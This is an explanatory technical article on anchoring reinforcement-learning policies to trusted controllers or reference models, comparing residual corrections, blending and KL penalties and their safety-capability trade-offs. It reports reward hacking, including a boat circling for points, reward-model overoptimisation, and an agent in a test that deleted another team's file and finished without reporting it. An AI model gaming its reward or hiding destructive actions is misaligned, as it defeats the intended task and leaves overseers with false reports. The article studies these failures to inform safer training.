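# Anchoring learned policies to a trusted controller: the trade between safety and capability

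## What it means to anchor a learned policy to a trusted one

Anchoring is a way of training a machine to perform better while limiting or penalizing departures from behaviour people already trust. The trusted behaviour might come from a controller that an engineer wrote for a robot arm, or from a language model whose behaviour its developers know fairly well. The strictness of the limit or penalty affects both how badly training can go wrong and how much it can improve the machine's performance.

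A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The state describes the situation at a given moment. For a car, the state might be its speed and distance from the centre of the lane, and the action might be a steering command. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The anchor is the trusted policy. Engineers often build an anchor from control theory or a rough model of the system, and researchers call this a control prior. In language-model training, the anchor is usually the model that training starts from, and is called the reference model.

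Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After each action, the policy receives a number called the reward and the state changes. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. It aims to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves a crowd of network users while its battery runs low. Flying to the charger earns the drone more reward over the whole mission, even though staying put would earn more now.

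### Why free trial and error is capable and dangerous

Trial and error can find good actions that nobody knows how to write down. Hand-built controllers follow a path very well, as *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) points out, but contact and friction are hard to model, and assembling parts involves both. A robot can learn without a model of friction, but it has to touch things to learn, and early in training it cannot predict the results well. The paper treats exploration as a safety concern for this reason.

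A policy with complete freedom can also fail to learn. Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, trained simulated robots on tasks such as inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance, with a reward only for success. Random exploration on tasks that need this precision often produces no successes, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Training that succeeds once may also fail when repeated. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce the results of 100 training runs on one simulated walking task. Many runs reached high rewards, but the results varied enormously with the random starting point.

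More training does not fix a faulty reward. Designers usually want something they cannot measure directly, so they train on a measurable stand-in, the proxy reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the trained boat found a lagoon and went in circles, hitting the same targets again and again (retold in Google DeepMind, 2020). This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises the proxy reward without improving the intended outcome, or while making it worse.

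Language models show the same pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of a person. The score kept climbing, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The problem persists in finished products. Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, tested current models in 25 scenarios in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

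*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such failures result from optimising proxies with capable models, not from particular training choices. Gray Swan's range suggests that developers' choices, of which anchoring is one, matter a good deal, even if the underlying pressure is always there.

### Three forms of anchoring

An anchor can enter through the action that the system executes or through the objective that training maximises.

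| Form | Formula | Tighter with | Limit or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | a = a_anchor + α·a_residual | smaller α | Hard limit, if the residual has a fixed range |
| Blending | a = [a_learned + λ·a_anchor]/(1+λ) | larger λ | Hard limit, if the learned action has a fixed range |
| Penalty | maximise reward − β·KL | larger β | Price |

Suppose a steering command ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). In some state, the anchor outputs 0.2, but the best command is 0.8, which nobody knows in advance.

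With addition, the anchor stays fixed and training learns only a correction, the residual policy. Yuan and colleagues squash the correction into the range from −1 to 1 and then multiply it by α. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give 0.1 as a typical α. At that value, the executed command stays between 0.1 and 0.3 whatever the correction. Johannink and colleagues added a learned action to a fixed controller with no size limit in the formula, so the formula does not limit how far the executed action can be from the controller's. Even with squashing, the limit applies to each component of the action separately. On a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom, corrections of nearly α in every one produce a total Euclidean distance of about 4.9α.

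Blending takes a weighted average of the two policies' actions. The anchor's weight is λ/(1+λ), so λ = 4 gives it 80%. If the anchor steers 0.2 and the learned policy proposes the ideal 0.8, the car steers (0.8 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.32. Since the learned policy's proposals range from −1 to 1, the command must stay between −0.04 and 0.36. The width of this range is always 2/(1+λ), but its position depends on the anchor. When the anchor steers 0.9, the command can range from 0.52 to 0.92. These limits hold only if the learned policy's output is bounded. If it could output 3.2 in the first example, the car would steer the ideal 0.8, and training could teach it to do so because the reward depends on the executed command.

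(The letters vary between papers. Ma and colleagues write λ for the size limit on the correction, and Cheng and colleagues use α for a learning rate.)

Neither formula makes sense for a language model, because no token lies 10% of the way from one word to another. But training can shift the probability of each token, and the third form works on those probabilities.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

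Suppose that in one state the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1, while the learned policy brakes with probability 0.6 and swerves with probability 0.4. Three measures describe the difference between the two policies in this state.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never take the same action, and here it is 0.3.

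An action's density ratio is its probability under the learned policy divided by its probability under the anchor. The ratio is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for swerving and 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 for braking.

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, weighted by the learned policy's probability of each action. Swerving contributes 0.4 × ln 4 ≈ 0.555 and braking contributes 0.6 × ln 0.67 ≈ −0.243, for a total of about 0.31 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The order of the two policies matters, since inverting the ratio and weighting by the anchor's probabilities gives about 0.23 nats.

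If the anchor never swerved, the density ratio for swerving and the KL divergence would both be infinite, while total variation would be only 0.4. The same problem arises with a hand-built controller that always outputs exactly 0.2. It gives every other command zero probability, so a policy that always steers 0.2001 has infinite KL divergence from it. To use a KL penalty with such a controller, a designer has to treat its output as the centre of a distribution over possible commands.

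To apply the penalty to the steering example, suppose both policies draw their commands from bell curves with standard deviation 0.1, the anchor's centred on 0.2 and the learned policy's on 0.2 + d. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is d²/(2 × 0.1²), or 50d². Suppose also that the reward rises by 1 for every 0.1 of extra steering towards the best command. Training then maximises 10d − 50βd², which peaks at d = 0.1/β. With β = 1, the average command settles at 0.3, where the policy gains 1 in reward and loses 0.5 in penalty.

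That matches the edge of the band under addition, but the two ties behave very differently when the reward changes. Tripling the reward moves the penalised policy to 0.5. Suppose a fault in the proxy reward gave 1,000 for any command above 0.9. Moving the average command to 1.0 incurs a penalty of 32 nats, so the penalised policy would go there, while the policy with α = 0.1 would stay below 0.3. Bista similarly notes that a penalty of 100 for crashing still leaves crashing worthwhile whenever the policy expects more than 100 in reward elsewhere. Unlike a limit, a penalty lets the policy move a long way in the few states where doing so raises the reward a lot. How useful that is depends on how far one trusts the reward.

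### Three meanings of "safe"

Engineers call quite different things safe, and an anchor that secures one may do nothing for the others.

The strictest meaning is that the system stays inside a bounded set of states, such as a car staying in its lane or a robot staying upright. Control theorists call this invariance. It can be absolute, holding against every disturbance within stated bounds, or probabilistic. For the probabilistic form, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to stay in the safe set for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ.

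Under a second meaning, the designer assigns a cost to each undesirable event and requires the expected total to stay below a threshold. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes formulations of this kind as giving up strict invariance for guarantees that hold on average or in probability. An average of 0.1 collisions per trip, for example, could mean one collision in every tenth trip or ten collisions in every hundredth.

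The two meanings are not equivalent, because a limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set, but not the reverse. If each step outside the set has a cost of 1 and the expected total is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of runs can leave the set, since every run that leaves has a cost of at least 1. But a system that leaves on 5% of runs and stays out for 20 steps each time has an expected cost of 1, twenty times the limit, even though it meets the probabilistic requirement exactly.

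The third meaning is that the learned policy's behaviour stays typical of the anchor, which is safe only to the extent that the anchor's own behaviour is safe. Bista explains that the KL penalty in language-model training keeps the model near the distribution of language it learned earlier, because a model that drifts away can exploit errors in the reward model.

For the first meaning, the anchor has to correct errors actively. Suppose a trolley sits on a track and each action is the distance it moves. One anchor moves the trolley halfway back to the centre at every step. If a learned correction adds at most 0.1 per step, a trolley that starts at the centre can never get further than 0.2 from it, because at that distance the anchor's pull of 0.1 cancels the largest possible push. Another anchor leaves the trolley where it is, which is safe on its own, but under the same limit on corrections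 the trolley can end up 10 units away after 100 steps. Limiting the corrections therefore does not always limit how far the system can drift, but a control prior with proven stability can ensure that it does. Cheng and colleagues prove such a result for blending, provided the learned action is bounded.

When safety is defined by a cost budget, such as a limit on average collisions per run, the guarantee depends less on how the anchor was designed and more on how it has performed. If the anchor averages 0.01 collisions per run, and no complete run is more than three times as likely under the learned policy as under the anchor, then the learned policy averages at most 0.03. This guarantee requires a cap on the density ratio of whole runs, which a limit on an average such as the KL divergence does not provide.

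A reference model by itself supports only the third meaning, because it has no stability proof and nobody can list the states it would keep a conversation in. Robot policies learned from human demonstrations are in much the same position, although staying close to them has practical value. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) reports that learning usually collapsed once the correction pushed the robot too far outside the situations in its demonstrations.

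### What a tighter anchor costs

The statistical terms variance and bias describe this trade-off. Variance is how much learned policies differ between training runs because of random seeds and finite samples. Bias is how far the anchor keeps the trained policy from the best policy.

In the earlier steering example, the anchor gives 0.2 and the best command is 0.8. Two training runs propose 0.6 and 1.0, which differ by 0.4 but average exactly 0.8. Blending them with the anchor at λ = 4 moves both towards 0.2, giving 0.28 and 0.36. This cuts the difference between the runs to 0.08, a fifth of what it was, but leaves their average 0.48 below the best command.

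Anchoring a learned policy more tightly preserves more of the trusted policy's behaviour, including its shortcomings. How much this matters depends on whether good actions lie near the trusted policy's. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* accepts that staying close may limit performance but judges the gain in stability well worth it, especially on real hardware. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) argues the opposite for robots that have seen only a few demonstrations, because near-optimal actions are not guaranteed to lie close to the base policy's. Its method gives the base policy's action to the learned policy as an input and lets the learned policy choose the whole action. The base policy still guides exploration, but there is no fixed limit on how far the robot can depart from it.

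## Adding a limited correction to a fixed controller

Researchers call the additive form of anchoring residual reinforcement learning. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, and Johannink and colleagues developed the method independently. Training goes as follows:

1. Freeze the controller, so that nothing in training can alter it.
2. Set the last layer of the correction's network to zero. The correction is then zero in every state, and the system starts out behaving exactly like the controller.
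3. In each state, compute the controller's action and the correction, add a little random noise so that the system tries new things, and execute the sum.
4. Record the state, the correction, the reward and the next state.
5. Adjust the correction to raise the total reward, and return to step 3.

Silver and colleagues treat learning the correction as ordinary reinforcement learning in a slightly different environment. Action a in state s now leads to state s′ with probability T(s, anchor(s) + a, s′) instead of T(s, a, s′). Any standard algorithm can train a policy in this environment without information about how the anchor computes its output, so the anchor can be a hand-written program or a slow planner.

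The zero start protects only the first moments of training. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to predict the total future reward of each action, and move the policy towards actions with high predicted reward. A new critic's predictions are close to random, so following them can make even a perfect policy worse. Silver and colleagues trained the critic alone before changing the policy, but performance still fell early in training and then recovered. The zero start does save time. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm to put a peg in a hole in 8 minutes with the zero start and 16 without it, and both versions ended at 100% success.

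### Dividing the work between control and learning

Johannink and colleagues had a robot arm lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without shifting them or tipping them over. They wrote the reward as a sum, f(robot) + g(objects), where f rewards moving the gripper to the gap and g rewards keeping the standing blocks upright and in place.

This division reflects what ordinary feedback control can do. A feedback controller measures the difference between where something is and where it should be, and acts to reduce it. That works well for the gripper, because the motors move it directly and engineers know its mechanics. The standing blocks move only through contact and friction, which such controllers handle badly. The designers also know only how the blocks should end up, so they have no path to give a controller. The controller therefore handles f from the start and leaves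 g to learning.

Every movement of the gripper can also disturb the blocks, so the split is not clean. Johannink and colleagues therefore trained the correction on the whole reward and gave it the positions of the robot and the blocks, while the controller used only the robot's position.

With the standing blocks aligned, the controller alone and the corrected controller each succeeded in 20 of 20 trials. When the researchers randomly turned the blocks 20° in either direction or left them aligned, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the corrected one in 15. Training the correction took about 8,000 samples, or three hours on the real robot. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate (15 of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%), but the gap between 2 and 15 is far too large to be due to chance. The correction had learned to nudge the turned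 blocks into line, which is hard to program by hand.

Silver and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, each with a controller flawed in a different way. The table gives success rates, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Flaw in the controller | Controller alone | With correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a target | Coarse planning, to save time | about 0.5 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
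| Push a slippery cube | Tuned for over five times the friction | about 0.45 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Pick up and place a cube | Reacts too strongly and oscillates | about 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0, with nearly 10 times the data |
| Drag a cube with a hook, noisy sensors | Relies on exact positions | about 0.15 | about 0.8 | negligible |
| Drag varied objects with a hook over bumps | Built for a cube on a flat table | 0.55 | just under 0.8 | negligible |
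| Push a cylinder with a seven-joint arm | Approximates a learned model | scored by reward | higher reward | same final reward, more slowly |

On the three easiest tasks, learning from scratch eventually did just as well as learning with the controller, so the controller reduced the data needed but didn't raise the final score. On the two hook tasks, the controller made learning possible, because random movements almost never earn a reward there.

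To find out why the controller helped, Silver and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch that used the controller only to suggest actions to try. This policy did better than one trained without the controller, but worse than adding a learned correction to the controller. On the noisy hook task, it achieved almost nothing in the first 5 million steps. The suggestions therefore explain part of the benefit. The rest seems to come from starting at the controller's level of skill and having an easier problem to solve.

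### An unlimited correction can undo the controller

None of these results depends on the final policy staying close to the controller. If nothing limits the correction, the sum can become any policy. If best(s) is the action of the policy that earns the most reward, the correction best(s) − anchor(s) makes the sum equal to best(s). For example, where the anchor commands 0.3 and the highest-scoring command is −0.5, a correction of −0.8 completely overrides the anchor. As long as the network can represent this difference, the best achievable reward is the same with or without the anchor. The anchor affects the initial policy and the states visited during training, but it doesn't restrict the final policy.

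Johannink and colleagues demonstrated this cancellation in simulation by adding a constant error to every command, as a badly calibrated machine might. The hand-built controller got steadily worse as the error grew, while the corrected one kept its performance because the correction learned to subtract the error. Cancelling a fault is useful, but training also cancels precautions that lower the reward. If a controller slows down near people and the reward depends only on speed, an unlimited correction will learn to add the speed back.

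Corrections oppose the anchor in practice too. In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) added learned joint torques to those of a humanoid robot's controller, which plans each movement by predicting the robot's motion a short way ahead. They describe the learned torques as "generally antagonistic" to the controller's, especially just before a foot was due to land. The combination walked better than the controller alone, so the opposition did no harm there. But a designer can't assume that a learned correction will be small and act in the same direction as the controller.

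Where training starts can still matter a lot, because training is finite and often settles on the first solution it finds. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, trained a robot to plug in connectors, with a reward based on how closely the camera image matched a picture of the inserted plug. Robots learning from scratch sometimes lowered the plug in front of or behind the socket, which looked right in the camera image. This form of reward hacking did not occur when the learned policy was added to a controller that kept pulling the plug towards the socket.

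Iavorskaia and colleagues saw something similar when a robot had to fit a lid into a vent, one edge first. A method that learned the whole policy sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts, and it followed the correct procedure in only 84% of trials. A correction on top of a policy copied from human demonstrations followed it in every trial. It was also slower, at 6.0 seconds per insertion against 2.0. Part of the difference is the shortcut itself, but on a hard peg task, where the two methods succeeded about equally often, the corrected policy still took 3.4 seconds against 2.7. (Iavorskaia and colleagues also penalised large corrections lightly and trained the correction to copy human interventions, so the anchor may not deserve all the credit.)

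The anchor does not guarantee a minimum level of performance either. On the easiest of Schoettler and colleagues' connectors, a USB plug, the controller alone succeeded every time. A correction learned by one algorithm from the image reward lowered the success rate to 0%, while another algorithm's correction kept it at 100%. Iavorskaia and colleagues also tested a residual method that learned without human help, starting from 100 demonstrations. After at most 45 minutes of training, it succeeded in 0% to 4% of trials, depending on the task, compared with 60% to 92% for a frozen policy trained on the same number of demonstrations. Longer training might have recovered the loss, but at that point the uncorrected policy would have been much better to deploy.

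### What a limit rules out

The obvious remedy is to cap the size of the correction at α. With α = 0.1 and a base action of 0.3, the policy can only choose actions from 0.2 to 0.4, so it can't reach a best action of 0.7. If the loss is the squared distance from the best action, the anchor alone has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16, and the best permitted correction reduces it to 0.3² = 0.09. Training can therefore remove at most 44% of the anchor's loss. Reaching 0.7 would require α = 0.4, which would also let the correction reverse the sign of the base action.

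How much the shortfall matters depends on what the action does. If the action moves a gripper by a small distance, the robot can make up the missing 0.3 over the next few steps and loses only a little time. If the action sets the braking force in an emergency, there may not be time to make up the shortfall.

Most recent work uses the limit with a different kind of anchor, often a large network trained to imitate demonstrations. This network stays frozen while a small one learns the correction. Policies trained by imitation typically fail when small errors carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors. Yuan and colleagues argue that a slight adjustment can often bring the robot back on course, so a small α should be enough.

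Their tests mostly support this. The final success rate was lower when α was too small, and learning was slow when α was too large, because big random corrections ruin most attempts. A wide range of α values between these extremes gave similar final success rates, from α = 0.1 to 0.5 for pushing a chair and from α = 0.03 to 0.1 for stacking a cube. Across all tasks and base policies, 15 of their 18 set-ups used an α between 0.1 and 0.3, and the full range was 0.03 to 0.8. A correction with α = 0.3 raised one base policy's success rate at inserting a peg from 15% to nearly 100%. Unlimited corrections did much worse, improving the stronger type of base policy on only three of six tasks and doing poorly with the weaker type.

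Yuan and colleagues also phased the correction in. At first the robot mostly executed the base action alone, and the share of steps that included the correction rose gradually to 100%. Phasing it in too fast could make training fail completely.

Researchers chose these limits to make learning work, and the limits are poor evidence of safety. Yuan and colleagues usually set α close to the scale of the actions in the demonstrations, with minor adjustments. A correction of that size can cancel a typical base action. They also found that only a few critical states need any adjustment, which supports applying the correction only in some states. A single α for the whole task has to be large enough for the state that needs the largest correction, so it allows equally large corrections everywhere else.

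### Small corrections can add up

The trolley example in the previous section showed that limiting each action limits where the system ends up only if the controller corrects errors. How far the system can drift depends on how strongly the controller corrects them. Let x be the distance from the target, and suppose the controller multiplies it by 0.9 at every step. If we add a constant offset of 0.1, the next distance is 0.9x + 0.1. Starting from zero, the distance grows to 0.1, 0.19, then 0.271, and eventually levels off at 1.0, where the controller removes as much as the offset adds. If the controller did not shrink errors at all, the distance would keep growing by 0.1 per step.

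In general, if the controller multiplies the error by a factor c < 1 at each step, corrections within ±α can't push a system that starts at the target more than α/(1 − c) away from it. The trolley had c = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so it stayed within 0.2. With the same α, the bound is 1 at c = 0.9 and 10 at c = 0.99, so it depends on how quickly the controller reduces errors as well as on the correction limit.

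The formula also shows how to choose a safe α. Real controllers recover only from moderate errors. If this one works up to a distance of 0.8, then α = 0.1 is too large, because the correction could push the system past 0.8. The largest safe value is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08.

Without a limit, the correction can prevent recovery. A correction of 0.2x raises the factor from 0.9 to 1.1, so the error doubles about every seven steps. Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed controller keeps the robot's own errors shrinking if one neglects the learned part. A stability proof of that kind doesn't cover the controller and correction together unless the correction is bounded.

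For a frozen imitation policy, nobody knows c, and on delicate tasks it may be close to 1 or above it. Ma and colleagues saw this when collecting data before training. They added random noise to the base policy's actions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to match a typical α. On the peg-insertion task, learning from the resulting data collapsed. A mostly constant offset, drawn afresh for each attempt with a standard deviation of 0.2, also led to complete failure on that task. The chair-pushing task was less affected by the noise. A peg with 3 mm of clearance leaves little room for errors to accumulate, but the designer could not have known from the size of α alone which of the two tasks was fragile.

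### Why small corrections are hard to learn

A small α also makes the correction harder to learn. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its input is the executed action, anchor + α × correction. Changing the correction by 1 changes this input by only α, so the slope of the critic's prediction with respect to the correction is α times its slope with respect to the executed action. At α = 0.1, the training signal for the correction is a tenth as strong. The anchor action also varies much more from state to state than the scaled correction does, so the critic can fit most of its data even if its predictions barely depend on the correction.

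Ma and colleagues (February 2026) give this as one of two reasons why residual learning needs so much data. The other is that the critic starts with no information about how good the base policy is, so its early estimates are misleading. They propose a simple remedy for each.

Before training, the method runs the base policy unmodified for 20,000 steps and stores the results for the critic to learn from. Without this data, the method failed entirely on the peg-insertion task. It also normalises each layer of the critic, rescaling the values to a standard average and spread so that large inputs don't drown out small ones. On the same task, this roughly doubled the critic's sensitivity to the correction.

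With both changes, the method reached about the same final success rates as earlier methods roughly five times faster across six simulated tasks. On peg insertion, it reached 90% success about six times faster than Yuan and colleagues' method. It also did not need the gradual phasing-in.

A small α can't be the whole explanation, though. Without normalisation, peg insertion failed almost completely at every limit Ma and colleagues tried, from 0.05 to 0.4. If the weak signal were the only problem, raising the limit eightfold should have helped. Normalisation often makes critics more stable for other reasons, which may explain some of the gain.

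Ma and colleagues also tried training the critic alone before the correction, much as Silver and colleagues had done, but this did not help and often slowed learning. This happened because their algorithm gives a bonus for unpredictable actions. A correction that starts near zero is almost perfectly predictable, so the bonus becomes a large penalty that outweighs the task reward, and the critic learns the penalty instead. Silver and colleagues used an algorithm without this bonus, so the two results do not conflict. Copying the critic-only training from one method to the other could still waste a lot of training time.

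All of this makes the permitted corrections quicker to learn, but it does not permit any new ones, so an action of 0.7 is still unreachable.

### Limiting the effect instead of the size

A cap on the size of corrections limits helpful and harmful ones alike. In the example above, a correction of −0.9x would bring the system to its target in one step. At a distance of 5, this correction is −4.5, which is safe but exceeds the limit set by α = 0.1. Close to the target, however, the cap allows a correction of +0.1x, which cancels the controller's recovery.

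Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, add a correction that is initially zero to a backup controller with a stability proof, and limit the correction's effect directly. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and decreases at every step under the backup controller. The corrected controller must preserve at least a fixed share of that guaranteed decrease and keep the system inside the region the proof covers.

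In the running example, x² can serve as the Lyapunov function. The controller alone reduces it by 19% per step. To achieve at least half of that reduction, the corrected system must bring the size of x to at most about 0.95 times its previous value at each step. If a training step proposes the correction 0.2x, the method replaces it with the nearest acceptable one, about 0.05x, but it leaves the correction −0.9x unchanged.

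Nobody can write down the set of safe parameters for a neural network, so Cao and colleagues estimate it locally. After each proposed update, they run the new policy on a set of test scenarios and measure how close it comes to violating each constraint. They use these measurements, those from recent updates, and an assumption about how sharply safety can change with the parameters to compute the update closest to the proposed one that should be safe. They then test this update, and if it fails, they assume sharper changes and compute a more cautious one. They argue by induction that every policy is safe, because the first is the backup controller, which is safe, and each later policy replaces a safe one only after passing the check.

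The induction requires the constraints to hold in every state of the region, but the method checks them only in a finite list of scenarios. It also estimates the smoothness constants from samples, and the analysis assumes a system without random disturbances. The tests have to run the proposed updates before the method has made them safe. On real hardware this could cause the accident the method is meant to prevent, so in practice the method needs a good simulator or a very well-protected test rig.

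In one of two small experiments, a network had to fit a curve that partly exceeded a limit on its output. The projected version followed the curve up to the limit and stayed within it, while a version trained with a penalty for violations still exceeded it. In the other, a controller for a simple moving mass was trained to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. Its behaviour moved towards the expert's, but it could still bring the mass to rest from the states where the backup controller could. The expert failed from many of those states. Cao and colleagues name conservativeness as the main limitation. The projection can shrink or redirect a dangerous update but does not include a search for other ways to improve, so training can stall at the edge of the safe set even when better safe policies exist elsewhere.

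## Blending a learned policy with a control prior: variance, bias and stability

Blending takes less work than projecting every update into a safe set, which requires a round of tests each time the policy changes. The system executes a weighted average of the learned action and the anchor's action, and a single number, λ, determines the learned action's weight. Cheng and colleagues call their version CORE-RL, for control-regularized reinforcement learning, and give two theorems, one on the variance and bias of the trained policy and one on how far the system can stray from its target. Both need corrections before anyone relies on them, because the bias proof covers a different kind of blend from the one the algorithm executes and the stability proof has a gap.

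Training goes as follows:

1. Build a control prior from the available knowledge of the system.
2. Create a learned policy with random initial parameters.
3. In each state, compute the prior's action u_prior and the learned policy's proposal u_learned, choose λ, and execute u = (u_learned + λ·u_prior)/(1+λ).
4. Record the states, actions and rewards.
5. After each episode, use the records to update the learned policy, and return to step 3.

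Step 5 can use any policy-gradient algorithm. Such an algorithm uses the recorded runs to estimate which small change to the network's parameters would raise the reward most, then makes that change. Cheng and colleagues tried three standard ones: DDPG, PPO and TRPO. The prior stays in place after training, so the finished controller is a blend of the prior and the learned policy.

### Averaging as a squared-distance penalty

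Averaging two actions looks quite different from penalising a policy for leaving its anchor, but Cheng and colleagues' Lemma 1 connects the two. Suppose we look for the action u that minimises

(u − u_learned)² + λ(u − u_prior)²

The first term penalises distance from the proposal, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Setting the derivative to zero gives (u − u_learned) + λ(u − u_prior) = 0, and solving for u gives the blend. With a proposal of 0.8, a prior action of 0.2 and λ = 4, the minimum is at 0.32, where the two terms total 0.288. The total is 0.36 at the prior's action and 1.44 at the proposal.

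Cheng and colleagues divide each squared distance by the variance of the exploration noise, which doesn't change the solution. For two Gaussians with equal variance, the KL divergence is half of this scaled squared distance, so the second term equals a KL penalty with weight 2λ.

The lemma's first term is the distance from the learned policy's proposal, and the reward does not appear in the lemma. The blend therefore maximises reward minus a penalty only in special cases, such as when the loss is the squared distance from the best action and the learned policy proposes exactly that action.

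Cheng and colleagues also rewrite the problem as a constrained one, in which the blend stays as close as possible to the proposal while keeping its distance from the prior below a threshold that depends on λ. For a fixed λ, the threshold has to change with the proposal. At λ = 4, a proposal 0.6 away from the prior gives a blend 0.12 away, and a proposal 3 away gives a blend 0.6 away. The blend keeps a fifth of any deviation at this λ, however large the deviation is, so fixing λ does not impose a hard limit on it, whereas α does impose one on a correction.

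Averaging shrinks the exploration noise too. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) shows that the noise variance is multiplied by the square of the learned policy's share, so at λ = 4 the standard deviation falls to a fifth. Cheng and colleagues don't scale down the noise in their proof of Lemma 1, but the lemma still holds because the calculation above does not involve the noise. However, an engineer who copies the exploration settings from an unblended system will get much less exploration than expected.

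### Setting the weight from prediction error

A fixed λ gives the prior the same influence in the first episode as in the thousandth. Cheng and colleagues also propose a λ that changes at every step and is larger where the critic predicts future reward badly. One step after the critic's prediction Q, the algorithm can compare it with the reward r that arrived plus the critic's new prediction:

δ = r + γ·Q(next state, next action) − Q(state, action)

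The factor γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The weight is λ = λ_max·(1 − e^(−C|δ|)), where the designer tunes λ_max and C. Since computing the error δ requires the next state, the algorithm uses the value from the previous step.

Suppose the critic predicted 10, the reward was 1, and the critic now predicts 8, with γ = 0.99. The error is 1 + 7.92 − 10 = −1.08. With C = 1 and λ_max = 10, λ is 6.6 and the prior gets 87% of the weight. If the error shrinks to 0.1 in magnitude, λ falls to 0.95 and the prior's weight falls to 49%.

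A small prediction error does not mean that the learned policy is good. On a task that rewards only success, a new critic that predicts about zero everywhere is almost perfectly accurate until the first success. λ is then close to zero, which gives an untrained policy nearly full control. The formula suits tasks with a reward at every step, and Cheng and colleagues' three training tasks are all of this kind. Using the previous step's error is also risky when conditions change abruptly, as when a robot's hand touches a surface. (Tian and colleagues instead train a network to choose the weight for each state.)

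### How much the variance falls

The variance part of Theorem 1 concerns a single update. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies its estimated gradient g by a learning rate η and adds the result to the parameters. For small η, this changes the learned action in a given state by about η·J·g, where J measures how strongly the action responds to each parameter. The estimate g is noisy because it comes from a finite number of runs, so the updated action has a variance of about η²·J·Var(g)·Jᵀ. Blending multiplies the learned action by 1/(1+λ), and so its variance by 1/(1+λ)². The prior's contribution is fixed and adds no variance. At λ = 4, the variance is 1/25 of its value without the prior.

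The derivation is sound for a given amount of gradient noise, but a smaller learning rate would achieve the same reduction in variance. Variance is proportional to η², so dividing η by 5 also cuts the variance of one update to 1/25, without a prior or the bias it introduces. Cheng (2021), in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, accordingly restates the result as a reduction for the same learning rate. Neither the original paper nor this thesis chapter compares blending with using a smaller learning rate.

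Both methods also shrink the useful part of each update to a fifth, so the executed action needs about five times as many updates to move the same distance. If the errors in different updates are independent, their variances add, and the total variance over that distance is 5 × 1/25 = 1/5 of the original. This is a much smaller reduction than the theorem's figure.

Blending has other advantages over a low learning rate that the theorem does not cover. If proposals stay between −1 and 1, two training runs at λ = 4 cannot execute actions more than 0.4 apart in the same state, however long they train, whereas two runs with a low learning rate can still end up at opposite extremes. The prior also steers early training towards sensible states, which can affect what the policy eventually learns. Jeon and colleagues found that adding their control prior greatly changed the outcome of training, even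 with the same rewards. The final behaviour ranged from physically unrealistic to good enough for a real robot.

Gradient noise may not be the main reason training runs differ. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained a DDPG-type algorithm to control simulated bodies from camera images, with 40 runs on each of five tasks. On the walking task, most of the variance came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. Runs that shared their initial parameters and initial experience ended up with almost uncorrelated scores, so unlucky starting conditions did not explain the failures.

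In the failed runs, the network's raw outputs had become so large that the function squashing them into the range from −1 to 1 was nearly flat, so changing the parameters had almost no effect on the action and learning stalled. Normalising the features inside the network, together with other fixes, cut the standard deviation by more than a factor of three on average across 21 tasks and also raised average reward. An engineer whose only problem is inconsistent training should probably try such fixes before accepting the bias of a prior.

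### How far the prior holds the policy back

Theorem 1 bounds the blended policy's bias, measured as its total variation distance from the best policy. Let D be the total variation distance between the prior and the best policy. If the learned policy would converge to the best policy without the prior, the bias is at most λ/(1+λ) × D, which is 80% of D at λ = 4. The bias is also at least D minus 1/(1+λ) times the total variation distance between the learned policy and the prior.

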